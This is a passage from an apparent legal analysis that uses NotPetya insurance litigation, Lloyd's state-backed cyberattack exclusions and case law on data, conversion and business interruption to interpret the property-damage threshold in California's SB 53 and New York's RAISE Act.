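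The judges then checked this conclusion against the history of the clause. Insurers have used war exclusions since the eighteenth century, and the phrase "hostile or warlike action" or similar wording since the 1950s. No earlier court had applied that exact wording to a cyberattack, so the judges looked at cases on similar clauses. Insurers had won when a flare from military operations near Saigon burned down a milk plant, and when a maker of Agent Orange sought coverage for its settlement with Vietnam veterans. They had lost when hijackers blew up a Pan Am airliner and when fighting between factions damaged a Holiday Inn in Beirut.

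The judges compared the case to a 1922 decision about two merchant ships that collided in a wartime convoy. The ships were traveling together only because of the war, but bad navigation caused the collision, so the owner's war-risk insurance did not cover the loss. The judges thought NotPetya's link to military action was similarly weak.

The trial judge, Thomas Walsh, had reached the same result in December 2021. He pointed out that the insurers knew governments sometimes launch cyberattacks but had left their wording virtually unchanged for years, so Merck could expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare. The appellate judges were more cautious and declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. An insurer would have a much stronger case if an attack switched off a city's air defenses just before an invasion.

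The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to review the decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). Merck and the remaining insurers reached a confidential settlement before the court heard the case. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports that three of those insurers notified the court on January 3, 2024, just before oral argument was due to start.

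### The remark that the attack "caused property damage"

One line of the appellate opinion seems to answer the question the AI laws leave open. At the end of their account of the facts, the judges wrote that the attack "caused property damage" but that there was no evidence it had caused bodily injury or death. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make the same distinction in their two thresholds, so someone arguing that a cyberattack can damage property would want to quote this line.

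That sentence is *dictum*, however, meaning a remark that the court did not need to reach its result. None of the insurers' arguments on appeal depended on whether NotPetya had damaged property, so Merck would have won for the same reasons without the remark. Later courts may have to follow a holding, which is a ruling on a point that the court had to decide, but they are free to disregard dictum.

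The line is still weak evidence of ordinary usage, since three judges evidently found it natural to call the harm done by a computer program "property damage." But they were describing an attack that infected more than 40,000 machines, under policies that expressly treated corrupted data as physical damage. They also didn't say which of Merck's losses they meant, so the sentence is consistent with counting only the ruined machines and data or with counting the lost sales as well.

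### Mondelez v. Zurich

The Mondelez case involved less money but came closer to a trial verdict. *Cyber Insurance*, a legal analysis Ferland wrote while the case was pending, describes the complaint Mondelez filed in an Illinois court in October 2018. Mondelez alleged that NotPetya had entered its systems twice and left 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops permanently unusable. It claimed losses of more than $100 million, including property damage, disruption to supply and distribution, unfilled orders and reduced margins.

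In that list, Mondelez's lawyers separated property damage from unfilled orders and lower margins, as a supporter of the narrow reading would. But they were listing losses they thought the policy covered. They had no reason to care whether a lost order was also property damage, because Mondelez wanted its insurer to pay for both.

Zurich American had sold Mondelez an all-risk property policy similar to Merck's. The Mondelez policy covered "physical loss or damage to electronic data, programs, or software", including loss caused by malicious code. A separate provision covered actual losses and extra expenses while data-processing equipment was out of operation.

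Mondelez's data clause differed from Merck's. Merck's insurers had agreed that corrupted data counted as physical damage, whereas Zurich had agreed to cover physical damage to data, which leaves some room to argue about whether encrypting a file damages it physically. A ruling on that question would have been useful for interpreting SB 53, although the word "physical" would still have complicated its use. But when Masters described the case shortly before trial, the jury was due to consider only two issues, and this wasn't one of them.

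Zurich's war exclusion was almost identical to the one in Merck's policies. According to Mondelez's complaint, Zurich wavered over using it. Zurich denied the claim on June 1, 2018, withdrew the denial in July, and denied the claim again on October 9, the day before Mondelez sued. Between the two denials, it promised a partial payment of $10 million, which Mondelez said never came.

Ferland thought Mondelez had the better argument, because Zurich had expressly agreed to cover damage from malicious code and a broad reading of the war exclusion would take away part of the coverage it had sold. Judge Walsh's ruling for Merck later gave Mondelez some support, although Michael Menapace, an insurance lawyer, told AM Best (2022) that the ruling could persuade the Illinois judge but would not be binding.

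The jury was also due to decide how many policy limits applied. One release of NotPetya had shut down a set of Mondelez's servers on June 22, 2017, and another had shut down a different set on June 27. The policy reportedly defined an "occurrence" as a "discrete event", and the parties disagreed about whether there had been one or two. The AI laws raise a similar problem, because the billion dollars must arise from "a single incident". If an AI agent attacks the same company twice in a week and causes $600 million in property damage each time, the damage passes the threshold only if the two attacks count as one incident. A verdict on this point would have been a rare example of a jury counting cyber events, though it would not have bound a court reading SB 53.

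Mondelez and Zurich settled on October 27, 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to close, according to *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022). They did not disclose the terms, and the case ended without a verdict or any ruling on war, data or the number of events.

### How insurers rewrote their exclusions

Judge Walsh had faulted the insurers for keeping old wording, and parts of the industry soon changed it. The best-documented changes come from Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance. In August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Lloyd's announced that standalone cyber policies must exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks. According to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023), the rule applied from March 31, 2023, unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise.

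Lloyd's was worried about systemic risk, the danger that one event hits many policyholders at once. A government that wants to disrupt another country may design an attack to do that. Some syndicates disliked the rule because they thought it would put them at a disadvantage against insurers outside Lloyd's, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024).

Insurers responded with many different clauses, which Lloyd's sorted into seven types to keep track of them. In May 2024, Lloyd's tightened the rules for some of these types in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, a bulletin by its chief underwriting officer (Turk, 2024). Suppose, for example, that a government launches an attack like NotPetya that seriously impairs Ukraine's ability to function, and the malware also wipes computers at a factory in New Jersey. Whether the exclusion removes the factory's cover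 depends on the type of clause and on whether the attack was part of a war in which the United States was not fighting.

| Type of clause | Attack outside a war | Attack as part of a war | Use at Lloyd's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1: excludes all state-backed attacks | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Type 2: excludes attacks in war, and all losses from peacetime attacks that significantly impair a state | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
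| Type 3: as type 2, but keeps cover for peacetime losses outside the impaired state | Not excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Type 4: as type 3, but also keeps cover for wartime losses outside the warring states | Not excluded | Not excluded | Barred for policies starting from January 1, 2025 |

Types 1 and 2 differ for smaller attacks. If a foreign intelligence agency wiped one company's computers in peacetime and no state suffered significant impairment, only type 1 would exclude the loss. Type 5 is a variant of types 2 and 3 that depends on whether a state responded with force and whether the attack had a broad effect on infrastructure. Type 6 is for clauses that Lloyd's had permitted temporarily. Type 7 is for policies with no clause or with one that breaks the 2022 rules, and Lloyd's barred it for insurance policies starting on or after July 1, 2024. Reinsurers, which insure insurers,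 had slightly longer to adapt. A syndicate can still cover cyberattacks in a conventional war, but it has to do so clearly and distinctly, for example in a separate product.

These clauses would matter a great deal to a future policyholder in Merck's position, but they do almost nothing to define property damage. The seven types depend on who was behind an attack, whether it was part of a war, where the losses fell and how badly a state suffered, not on whether the policyholder lost data, machines or sales. Also, the Lloyd's rules apply to cyber policies and the cyber sections of mixed policies, whereas Merck and Mondelez both sued on property policies.

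The two *Merck* rulings give limited guidance on how the new Lloyd's clauses will work, because they interpret the old wording. After the 2024 settlement, Zywave, an insurance information company, described them as the only case law from the NotPetya disputes. A court applying one of the new clauses would probably have to decide who carried out the attack, a question the New Jersey courts avoided.

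An insurer could find it hard to prove that a state was responsible for a cyberattack. Ferland noted that the United States, Britain and Ukraine had publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya, but thought it unlikely that an insurer could force governments to hand over classified evidence in a private contract dispute. However, an insurer in a civil case only has to show that a state was more likely than not responsible.

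### What carries over to the AI laws

The rule that courts resolve doubts about a policy's wording against the insurer does not apply to SB 53. The law is not a contract, and the developers who have to follow it did not write it, so there is no drafter for a court to rule against. If a judge finds that "loss of property" in a policy could reasonably include or exclude copied data, and rules for the policyholder because of that doubt, the judge has found only that the wider meaning is reasonable. A court applying SB 53 would still have to decide which meaning is better.

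If a court rules for the insurer despite a presumption in favor of the policyholder, it has usually concluded that the policyholder's reading was unreasonable. A ruling for an insurer is therefore stronger evidence against counting a type of loss as property damage than a ruling for a policyholder is in favor of it. This doesn't hold if the insurer won because of a word such as "physical" that is missing from the property threshold in the AI laws.

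A court interpreting the AI laws can use part of the method in *Merck*, where the judges asked what the disputed words had meant in earlier cases and what setting they belonged to. The judges' refusal to adopt the broadest dictionary meaning is less useful, because they were applying a special rule for insurance exclusions, and the property threshold in the AI laws is not an insurance exclusion. This weakens the case as support for a developer who might cite it to argue that "property" does not cover every kind of financial interest.

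A developer could also borrow Judge Walsh's point about drafting. By 2025, insurers had been writing separate clauses for corrupted data and for downtime for years, and legislators who had cyberattacks in mind could have done the same. The argument is fair but weaker for a statute, because an insurer prices each type of loss and has good reason to list them separately. The legislatures were writing a single threshold for cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI systems, and may have wanted a phrase general enough for all of them.

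Neither law has a war exclusion. Both exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a lawful cyber operation by the US military but not an attack by a foreign state, even in wartime. If a foreign military used a frontier model in an attack as destructive as NotPetya, the developer could not avoid reporting it just by showing that a government was responsible.

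Under section 1427(3) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may still assert that another person, entity or factor is responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. That could help a developer in a dispute over blame, but it does not exclude attacks by foreign states from the definition or the reporting duty.

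State involvement could still matter indirectly, because a cyberattack that humans closely supervise generally falls outside the definition. If military hackers approved each step, their attack would be treated like one by a ransomware gang that closely directs a model. That would not be true if they released an agent and let it spread between companies on its own. NotPetya infected 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds, too fast for anyone to have approved each infection. But speed alone may not determine whether humans supervised an attack, since a person can do so by setting its limits in advance and watching for mistakes.

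## Is destroyed, encrypted or copied data damaged or lost property?

Merck's insurers had agreed in writing that corrupted data was physical damage. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such clause, so an erased or stolen file counts toward the billion-dollar threshold only if the file was someone's property and it was damaged or lost. A company that owns a customer database might still fail to show damage or loss if a thief copied every record but left the original complete and working on the company's servers.

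### Domain names, printouts and laundry routes

*Kremen v. Cohen* (2003) is a leading case on digital property under California law. Gary Kremen registered the domain name sex.com in 1994. A con man named Stephen Cohen later sent the registrar, Network Solutions, a forged letter claiming that Kremen's business had abandoned the name, and Network Solutions gave it to Cohen without contacting Kremen. A court ordered Cohen to pay $65 million, but he moved his money offshore and disappeared, so Kremen pursued Network Solutions instead. Judge Kozinski ruled for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that Network Solutions could be liable for conversion, the civil wrong of taking or disposing of someone else's property as if it were one's own.

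Under the three-part test Judge Kozinski applied, a property right exists if the interest can be precisely defined, someone can possess or control it exclusively, and the purported owner has a legitimate claim to that exclusivity. A domain name passed because the registrant alone decides where it leads, and people buy and sell domain names, sometimes for millions of dollars.

A private customer database would probably pass too. The company can say exactly what is in it, can keep everyone else out, and has a good claim to do so because it gathered the records. Next week's ticket sales would probably fail, since no airline controls whether travelers buy from it. This weakens the argument that lost sales are themselves lost intangible property. A California appeals court similarly refused in 1927 to treat a laundry route, the business of collecting washing from a set of customers, as something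 a person could convert. That case is weak authority because Kozinski thought the court had ignored a binding precedent, but his own test gives little help to a business claiming sales that no customer had promised.

Network Solutions had argued that conversion covers an intangible right only if a document represents it, as a share certificate represents a share. Kozinski found that California's rule was not that strict. He relied partly on a 1941 case in which someone destroyed some of the index cards holding a customer list, and the owner recovered the value of the lost information as well as that of the cards. He added that it would be a "curious jurisprudence" if burning a company's file room were conversion but hacking in and deleting its data were not.

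That comparison closely fits a destructive cyberattack, but it was only an illustration, because nobody had deleted Kremen's domain name. The ruling is also a federal court's estimate of state law, so a California judge interpreting SB 53 could disagree. In an earlier order in the case, *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), the Ninth Circuit had asked the California Supreme Court whether a domain name could be converted, and that court declined to answer.

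In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mut. Ins. Co.* (2007), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that an insurance agent could sue Nationwide for converting his data. The agent, Louis Thyroff, sold Nationwide's policies and kept customer records and personal emails on office computers he leased from the company. Nationwide canceled his contract in September 2000, and the next day it took the computers back and cut off his access to everything on them. According to Dorsey's *Conversion of eData* (2007), the court reasoned that a document on a hard drive has the same value as a paper one in a filing cabinet, and that the law had to keep up with how much people rely on computers.

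The holding is narrower than that reasoning. It covers electronic records that were "indistinguishable from printed documents" (quoted in Legal Newsline, *New York High Court answers conversion question*), and the court declined to consider other kinds of virtual information. New York trial judges have since been cautious. *The slow expansion of conversion claims to cover intangible property* (Hall and Archer, 2020) describes a 2019 case in which an investor claimed that a company had withheld about 300,000 of his shares. The judge dismissed the conversion claim because the investor had no certificates or other physical evidence of the shares.

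This caution should matter less under the RAISE Act, which covers intangible property, but a New York judge used to looking for something like a printout may hesitate to treat a stream of sensor readings or an AI model's weights as property. For ordinary business records, the argument that data is property is strong in both states. The harder question is whether a particular attack damaged the data or caused its owner to lose it.

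### How the word "physical" decided the insurance cases

California's main insurance ruling on lost data is the Court of Appeal's *Ward Ins. v. Employers Ins.* (2003). In November 1999, Ward General was updating the database it used to service its clients' insurance policies when, according to its lawyers, an operator accidentally pressed the delete key. Ward General spent $53,586.83 restoring the data and claimed another $209,442.80 for lost income and productivity. Its insurer paid $5,000 and refused the rest, and the court agreed with the insurer.

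The policy covered "direct physical loss of or damage to" the firm's property. The judges followed dictionary definitions from "physical" to "material" to "tangible" and concluded that a physical loss must involve something a person can touch, which excludes information. An operator can rearrange or erase the data on a magnetic disk without damaging the disk.

But the judges did not question that Ward General had lost its data. They wrote of "the loss of the database" and its "consequent economic loss", and rejected the claim because the data was intangible. SB 53 does not require property to be tangible, so most of the opinion's reasoning would help a victim arguing that deleted records are lost property.

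The judges also rejected, as strained, a reading in which "physical" applies only to "loss" and the policy covers any kind of "damage". They explained that when a charity asks for used shirts, pants and shoes, nobody thinks the shoes should be new. That reading would not have helped Ward General anyway, because another clause required the cause of the loss to be a "risk of direct physical loss". The judges therefore never had to decide what "damage to property" means by itself, which is the question SB 53 raises.

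The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a similar dispute over a liability policy the same year. America Online (AOL) released version 5.0 of its internet software in October 1999, and customers complained that it altered their other software, lost stored data and crashed their operating systems. Stanford CIS's *Fourth Circuit Rules Damage Caused by AOL Software did not Constitute Property Damage* (2003) reports that AOL settled 43 consolidated lawsuits for $15.5 million. AOL wanted its insurer, St. Paul, to pay for its legal defense, but the policy covered only "physical damage to tangible property" belonging to others.

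AOL lost *America Online, Incorporated v. St. Paul Mercury Insurance Company* by two votes to one, with Judge Niemeyer writing for the majority. Parker Poe's *Court Rules That Damage to Computer Software Is Not "Physical Damage to Tangible Property"* (2004) quotes the conclusion that the policy did not cover "damage to data and software, i.e., the abstract ideas, logic, instructions and information". Judge Traxler dissented. He thought state courts had not yet settled whether software was tangible, but saw no need to decide, because the customers had also alleged damage to their computers. The judges disagreed about tangible property, and none of them had to decide whether a customer whose files had vanished had lost property of any kind. The majority did refer to "damage to data".

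Robins Kaplan's *Physical but Not Tangible Electronic Data Losses* found that policyholders with liability policies of this sort had generally been unable to persuade courts that stored data was tangible property unless the policy specifically covered data.

In a more recent case, a thief took a Virginia homeowner's cryptocurrency, and the homeowner claimed on his household policy. The trial judge ruled in 2023 that the theft was not a "direct physical loss" because cryptocurrency exists only virtually, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed, according to Simpson Thacher's *Fourth Circuit Affirms That Theft of Cryptocurrency Is Not a Direct Physical Loss* (2024). Most people would say that the homeowner had lost something, but his claim failed because the loss had to be "physical", a word that neither AI law contains.

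The main ruling in a policyholder's favor, *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro*, came from a federal trial court in Arizona in April 2000. Ingram Micro, a wholesale distributor of computer products, lost power, which caused serious outages and then data loss (Insurance Journal, 2000). Its policy covered "direct physical loss or damage". The court held that physical damage included loss of access, use and functionality, not only physical harm to the circuitry. IRMI's *Physical Damage in the First-Party Property Policy*, an insurance trade commentary, called this a surprise and noted that the court had dismissed definitions requiring physical harm as "archaic".

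The Arizona court supported its definition with computer-crime statutes that already treated interference with data as damage. Someone arguing that data counts under SB 53 could make the same argument, but a definition written for prosecutions may be too broad for a catastrophe threshold.

*Ingram Micro* is also a weaker precedent now. In a 2023 decision about businesses closed during the pandemic, the Ninth Circuit predicted that Arizona's supreme court would follow an "overwhelming consensus" that temporary loss of use is not direct physical loss or damage. That prediction undermines *Ingram Micro*'s reasoning about use and functionality, but it is less relevant to erased data, because the closed businesses had not had anything erased. Insurers have also addressed electronic data in their standard policy forms, according to Robins Kaplan's *Emerging Law on Electronic Data Insurance*, so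 later disputes have often depended on wording that Ingram Micro's policy lacked.

A Texas appeals court also ruled for a policyholder, Lambrecht, which lost data when a virus attacked its computers. But Lambrecht's policy mentioned "electronic media and records", and Parker Poe's *Computer Virus Ruled an Accident and Physical Loss* (2005) concludes that the result depended largely on those words. The Texas ruling is therefore no better a guide to the AI laws than *Ward* is, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act neither name data, as the Texas policy did, nor require something physical, as the California policy did.

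### Wiped data, with and without a backup

The easiest case for the victim is one where an AI agent erases, say, an engineering firm's drawings and every backup. The firm owned the drawings and no longer has them, which is what "loss of property" means in ordinary English. The California case about the index cards supports counting the value of the information. So does *Retail Systems*, a 1991 Minnesota case about a missing computer tape that held a political party's voter survey. The court treated both the tape and its data as tangible property, and the lost data increased the damages. The *Ward* court distinguished that case because the tape itself had disappeared, but that difference should not matter where intangible property counts.

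If the firm restores the drawings from a backup by Thursday, whether it lost property depends on whether the property was the information, which survived, or the files on the server, which the agent destroyed and the firm replaced. Treating the files as the property is closer to how people think about physical goods. A publisher whose warehouse burns down has lost the books inside it, even if identical copies are safe in another warehouse.

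Judge Kozinski's opinion offers some support for that view. Network Solutions pointed out that the data behind a domain name is copied on many machines, and argued that an intangible not represented by a single document could not be converted. Kozinski replied that more than one document can be evidence of a share of stock, so duplication does not stop something from being property. But he was not asked whether destroying one of several copies is a loss.

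On the narrow reading, the choice between the two views makes little difference to the total, because the loss would be the cost of restoring the files. That cost may be a few hours of a technician's time. Restoration made up about a fifth of Ward General's claim, and the rest was income and productivity lost while the company recovered.

On this approach, the same attack could count as far more property damage at a company without good backups than at one with them, where it might count as almost none. Property damage has always depended partly on the victim's precautions, such as whether a warehouse that catches fire has sprinklers. A developer estimating the catastrophic risk of a model that can erase data therefore has to assume something about how many potential victims keep backups that the model cannot reach.

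### Encrypted files that somebody later unlocks

Ransomware usually encrypts a victim's files and leaves the encrypted versions on the machine. Without a working decryption key, the owner is in much the same position as if the attacker had erased them. If the key works, the owner gets the same files back, and a developer could argue that the attack delayed access to the files without ever damaging them.

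In the AOL case, the Fourth Circuit compared the customers' computers to a combination lock whose owner doesn't know the combination. Such a lock is useless, but it has no physical damage and works again as soon as somebody finds the combination. This analogy seems to help the developer. Deeth Williams Wall's *US Court Holds Damage to Software Not Property Damage* reports that the court also reasoned that when software stops working, the code is damaged and the hardware is not. This is less helpful to developers, because if code is intangible property, the court was describing damage to property.

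Encryption also changes the file, making it unreadable until someone decrypts it. People ordinarily call a thing damaged if it needs repair before anyone can use it, even if the repair fully restores it. A lockout that alters no data is different because nothing needs repair.

*Thyroff* suggests that even this difference may not be decisive in New York. Thyroff couldn't get at his records because Nationwide had the computers and the copies it had uploaded every day, but nobody had scrambled or deleted the records. The court still allowed him to sue for conversion. A ransomware victim could argue that it also lost its property while it was locked out, though that may last only a weekend, and Thyroff had lost access indefinitely.

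The history recounted in the New York case *Thyroff* suggests how to value a temporary loss. Under the medieval action for trespass to goods, an owner who was offered the goods back had to accept them, and could recover only for harm to the goods and for being without them in the meantime, which was usually much less than their full value. The later action that became conversion let the owner demand the full value, as if the wrongdoer had been forced to buy them. Modern conversion requires an interference serious enough to justify that remedy.

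By analogy, permanently locked files would count at their full value, while files recovered after four days would count for much less. The narrow reading would include the cost of unlocking the files, checking them for errors and replacing any that the key failed to open. The dispute over downtime includes whether the total should also cover the value of four days' lost use.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may arrive before the victims of an attack know whether they will recover any of, say, $2 billion worth of encrypted files. Neither statute specifies whether the developer should count the files as lost at that point or wait to see how many are recovered. A cautious developer would report, since the files are unusable at the time and an unnecessary report would do it little harm.

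### Data that a thief copies and leaves in place

Copying is the hardest of these cases because the owner still has the data. If somebody photographed a letter in your desk drawer, you would probably not say you had lost the letter, but you might well say you had lost your privacy, or the advantage of being the only person who knew its contents.

Most New York judges who have ruled on this in conversion cases require the owner to have lost access to the property. In *Jones Group*, a company alleged that three former employees had transferred its confidential files to their new employer. The court dismissed the conversion claim in 2014 because the company still had its data, and noted that Thyroff had lost his. In a 2017 case involving Major League Baseball's digital arm, another judge dismissed a claim over trade secrets in a binder that the owner had got back. Hall and Archer found one decision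 that went the other way, about a betting company that showed live horse races on its website without permission for 53 days. The judge allowed the claim even though the racing association had kept full access to its own broadcasts.

California's cases favor the owner more. In a 1977 decision that Kozinski relied on, the defendant had sold bootleg copies of musical recordings. The record company still had its recordings, but the court held that misappropriating and selling its intangible property was conversion. However, that defendant sold what he copied, which an AI agent has not yet done if it downloads a company's files and leaves them unread on a server.

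The strongest case for counting copied data involves trade secrets. A secret formula is valuable mainly because competitors don't have it, and under Kozinski's test, exclusive control is part of what makes it property. If an agent publishes the formula online, the owner can still read it, but nobody can restore its secrecy. The owner has lost the exclusive control that helped make the formula property, which fits "loss of property" better than "damage".

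Developers have two replies, both from insurance cases and neither conclusive. The first is *National Computer Systems*, a 1992 Minnesota decision that found no property damage in a dispute about confidential information in binders that belonged to Boeing. Adams (2003) explains that, on the court's reasoning, nobody had damaged or destroyed the information, whereas the data in *Retail Systems* was gone for good. But the policy required damage to tangible property, and *Ward* quotes the Minnesota court's remark that "the information itself was not tangible", so the same problem arises here.

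The other case is more useful to developers because its result did not depend on the word "physical". David Doyle, a collector, had insured wine that turned out to be worth much less than he believed. The California Court of Appeal (2018) ruled that he had "suffered a financial loss, but there was no loss to his covered property". Lewis Brisbois' *David Doyle v. Fireman’s Fund Insurance Company* quotes the insuring clause as covering "direct and accidental loss … to covered property" and argues that this meant loss to the wine, not to Doyle's finances or expectations. A developer could likewise argue that copying files may make their owner poorer but does nothing to the data.

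The comparison with *Doyle* doesn't hold for a published trade secret. Nothing happened to Doyle's wine while he was insured; he only discovered what it was worth. A secret formula, however, loses its secrecy when it is published. *Doyle* is a better guide to a case in which an agent copies a file, nobody uses or publishes the copy, and the owner's only complaint is that buyers now trust the company less.

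When somebody copies a hospital's patient records, the records keep most of their value to the hospital, which does not usually profit from being the only holder. The patients lose privacy, which is important, but they might struggle to show that a diagnosis is property they owned. Whether the hospital's bills for investigators, lawyers and letters to patients count is a separate question from whether anyone damaged the records.

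Copying data alone seems a weak basis for counting a loss, while publishing a valuable secret or giving it to a competitor seems a fairly strong one. On the narrow reading, some of the most common data breaches would therefore not count toward the property figure, even when they affect millions of people.

### Putting a price on data

If data counts as damaged or lost property, someone has to decide how much its loss counts toward the billion-dollar threshold. Suppose that eight oil companies each own a survey of the rock under a different stretch of seabed, and an AI agent erases all eight surveys in a single incident.

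| Measure | Each survey | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restoring it from a backup | $2 million | $16 million |
| Cost of recreating it by surveying again | $60 million | $480 million |
| Market value, or what another company would pay for it | $90 million | $720 million |
| Value to its owner, which already has drilling rights there | $150 million | $1.2 billion |

Only the value to the owners exceeds $1 billion. If the companies have backups, any figure except the $16 million would be hard to defend, since each company can restore its survey for $2 million. If they have no backups, it would make sense for each to spend $60 million repeating a survey worth $150 million, so $480 million is the natural total. The two larger figures are relevant only if nobody can repeat the surveys, perhaps because the companies have since built platforms over the sites.

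For data that nobody can recreate, the advantage of using market value is that outsiders can check it against real sales. But most business data is never sold. A customer list may be worth millions to the company that serves those customers and very little to anyone else, so a court that insisted on a sale price could treat a crippling loss as trivial. Using the data's value to its owner avoids that mistake, but that value usually depends on the owner's own forecasts. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident would have no access to those forecasts and no good way to challenge them.

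The older cases tend to measure the loss by value. The California court in the case of the destroyed index cards awarded the value of the lost information, and the traditional measure for conversion is the full value of the property at the time and place of the wrong. Those courts were compensating a single owner, who could testify about what the property was worth. When losses have to be added up across hundreds of victims, restoration bills are much easier to collect than valuations.

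If the agent copies the surveys and posts them online, the order of the two larger figures can reverse. The owners still have their surveys and drilling rights, so the data's value to them may hardly change. But its market value falls from $90 million each to nearly nothing, because nobody will pay for a file that is free to download. The loss is then close to $720 million by market value and close to zero by value to the owner. A developer that used value to the owner for erased data and market value for copied data would get the highest total in both cases, and one that wanted to avoid reporting could do the opposite.

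## Does downtime count as damage or loss?

After Ward General lost its database, the firm put its lost income and productivity at about four times the cost of restoring the data. Whether losses like these count toward the billion-dollar threshold may depend on why the victim's systems stopped. An attacker may damage data or machines, or may lock systems or flood them with traffic without otherwise harming them. Sometimes the owner shuts down working systems to keep an intruder from reaching them.

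Suppose a parcel company can't sort anything for ten days and loses $1.1 billion in income. In one version, an AI agent wipes the sorting software, which costs $100 million to rebuild. In a second, the agent sends the company's servers so much junk traffic that they can't respond to anyone else (a denial-of-service attack), but it alters nothing on them. In a third, the company finds the agent in its office email and disconnects the sorting system before the agent reaches it.

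| Why sorting stopped | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wiped the software | $100 million | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| The agent flooded the servers | $0 | $1.1 billion if an outage is itself harm to property, otherwise $0 | $1.1 billion |
| The company disconnected healthy systems | $0 | Probably $0 | $1.1 billion |

On the middle reading, the same ten days without income can add $1.1 billion to the total or nothing at all.

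### Undamaged buildings that nobody could use

In 2024, the top courts of California and New York ruled on cases in which businesses had lost the use of undamaged property. Another Planet, which runs live entertainment venues in California and Nevada, canceled its events during the COVID-19 pandemic and said it lost more than $20 million. Its insurer, Vigilant, covered lost income only if "direct physical loss or damage" to property caused the interruption. In *Another Planet Entertainment, LLC v. Vigilant Insurance Company* (Guerrero, 2024), all seven justices of the California Supreme Court agreed that the company had not alleged such loss or damage.

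They held that physical loss or damage requires a "distinct, demonstrable, physical alteration" that harms the property itself. The alteration can be microscopic, but Another Planet had not explained how the virus harmed the surfaces it landed on rather than the people who touched them. The justices also rejected the argument that a venue suffers a physical loss whenever its owner can't use it as intended. A closure order restricted Another Planet's lawful use of its venues without physically altering them.

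New York's Court of Appeals had reached a similar result three months earlier in *Consolidated Restaurant Operations v. Westport*, in an opinion by Judge Caitlin Halligan (Russell and Mann, *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*, 2024). The restaurant group claimed that the virus in its restaurants and government restrictions had forced it to suspend or substantially cut back operations (Insurance Journal, *New York's High Court Backs Insurer's Denial of COVID-19 Business Interruption Claim*, 2024). The claim failed because the group had not alleged "a material alteration or a complete and persistent dispossession of insured property" (quoted in Epstein and Keyes, 2024).

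This rule predates the pandemic. A survey in the Syracuse Law Review, *Insurance Law* (2024), describes the lower court in the New York case as upholding longstanding precedent. Rivkin Radler's *February 2024 New York Insurance Coverage Law Update* (2024) reports that the Court of Appeals acknowledged how badly restaurants had suffered but said its job was to interpret the policy, not rewrite it.

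Both policies paid for lost income only when it resulted from physical loss or damage, a limit the New York judges expressly noted (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, 2024). A developer could argue from this that insurance lawyers treat lost income as a consequence of property damage, not a kind of property damage. That is a good argument against the broad reading, but a weaker one against the middle reading, under which lost income also counts only once there is damage.

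### How much depends on the word "physical"

Neither AI law requires the damage or loss to be physical, so much of the reasoning in *Another Planet* does not apply. Guerrero cited a dictionary definition of "loss" that includes the harm of "being separated from someone or something", but explained that pairing "loss" with "physical" ruled out the wider meanings. Under a statute with only the words "loss of property", a company locked out of its own database could rely on the wider definition.

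The justices also relied on a clause that covered lost income during a "period of restoration", which included the time needed to repair or replace the property. This suggested that there had to be something to repair. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such clause.

Their treatment of closure orders also depends on the word. In 2023, a California appeals court accepted that a closure order caused a physical loss because it deprived a restaurant of important property rights. The Supreme Court disapproved that decision because an order affects only uses and rights, which are intangible. Under the AI laws, a right can itself be property, but that doesn't settle whether downtime counts. A company whose servers are flooded with traffic still has the legal right to use them, even though it can't do so in practice.

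Part of the opinion's reasoning does not depend on the word "physical". Guerrero wrote that a property policy "does not cover a particular intended use; it covers the property itself". She cited *Doyle*, the counterfeit wine case, as an example of a court applying much the same principle to a policy that did not contain the word. A developer could likewise argue that "damage to, or loss of, property" refers to the servers, which are unchanged once the junk traffic stops, and not to what their owner had planned to do with them.

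This is probably the developer's best argument from the pandemic cases, but it has limits even in insurance law. In a 1962 California appeals court case, a landslide had left a house partly hanging over a 30-foot cliff. The insurer argued that the house was undamaged. The court thought common sense required the opposite conclusion, since nobody could safely live there. Guerrero distinguished the house from the closed venues because the homeowners had been "effectively deprived or dispossessed" of it. On that view, an owner can lose property that is still intact if it becomes useless enough.

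New York's test supports the same conclusion, because a "complete and persistent dispossession" can satisfy it in place of a material alteration. An agent that changes every password and locks the owner out of its whole network has arguably dispossessed the owner completely. It is harder to say whether ten days is persistent. A flood of traffic fits the test less well, since the owner still controls its machines and can unplug them.

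### Loss of use in liability policies

Another Planet's second argument relied on a liability policy that Vigilant had also sold it, which defined property damage to include "loss of use of tangible property that is not physically injured". Under this definition, if a crane falls across the entrance to a bakery and the baker can't open, her claim against the crane company is for property damage, even though the bakery itself is unharmed.

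Guerrero agreed that this definition was broader, but gave it little weight in reading the property policy. She gave two reasons: the definition's loss-of-use part lacked the words "direct" and "physical", and liability insurance depends on what a policyholder owes to others. Both reasons help the case for counting downtime under the AI laws, which also lack the two words and concern harm that a developer's model does mostly to other people's property.

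A developer could reply that insurers had to add loss of use to their definition because "property damage" would not clearly have included it otherwise. That is a fair point, but people also write definitions to confirm what they think a term already means. The liability policy shows that counting loss of use as property damage is normal commercial practice, but not that the California and New York legislatures adopted it.

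### When interference injures a computer

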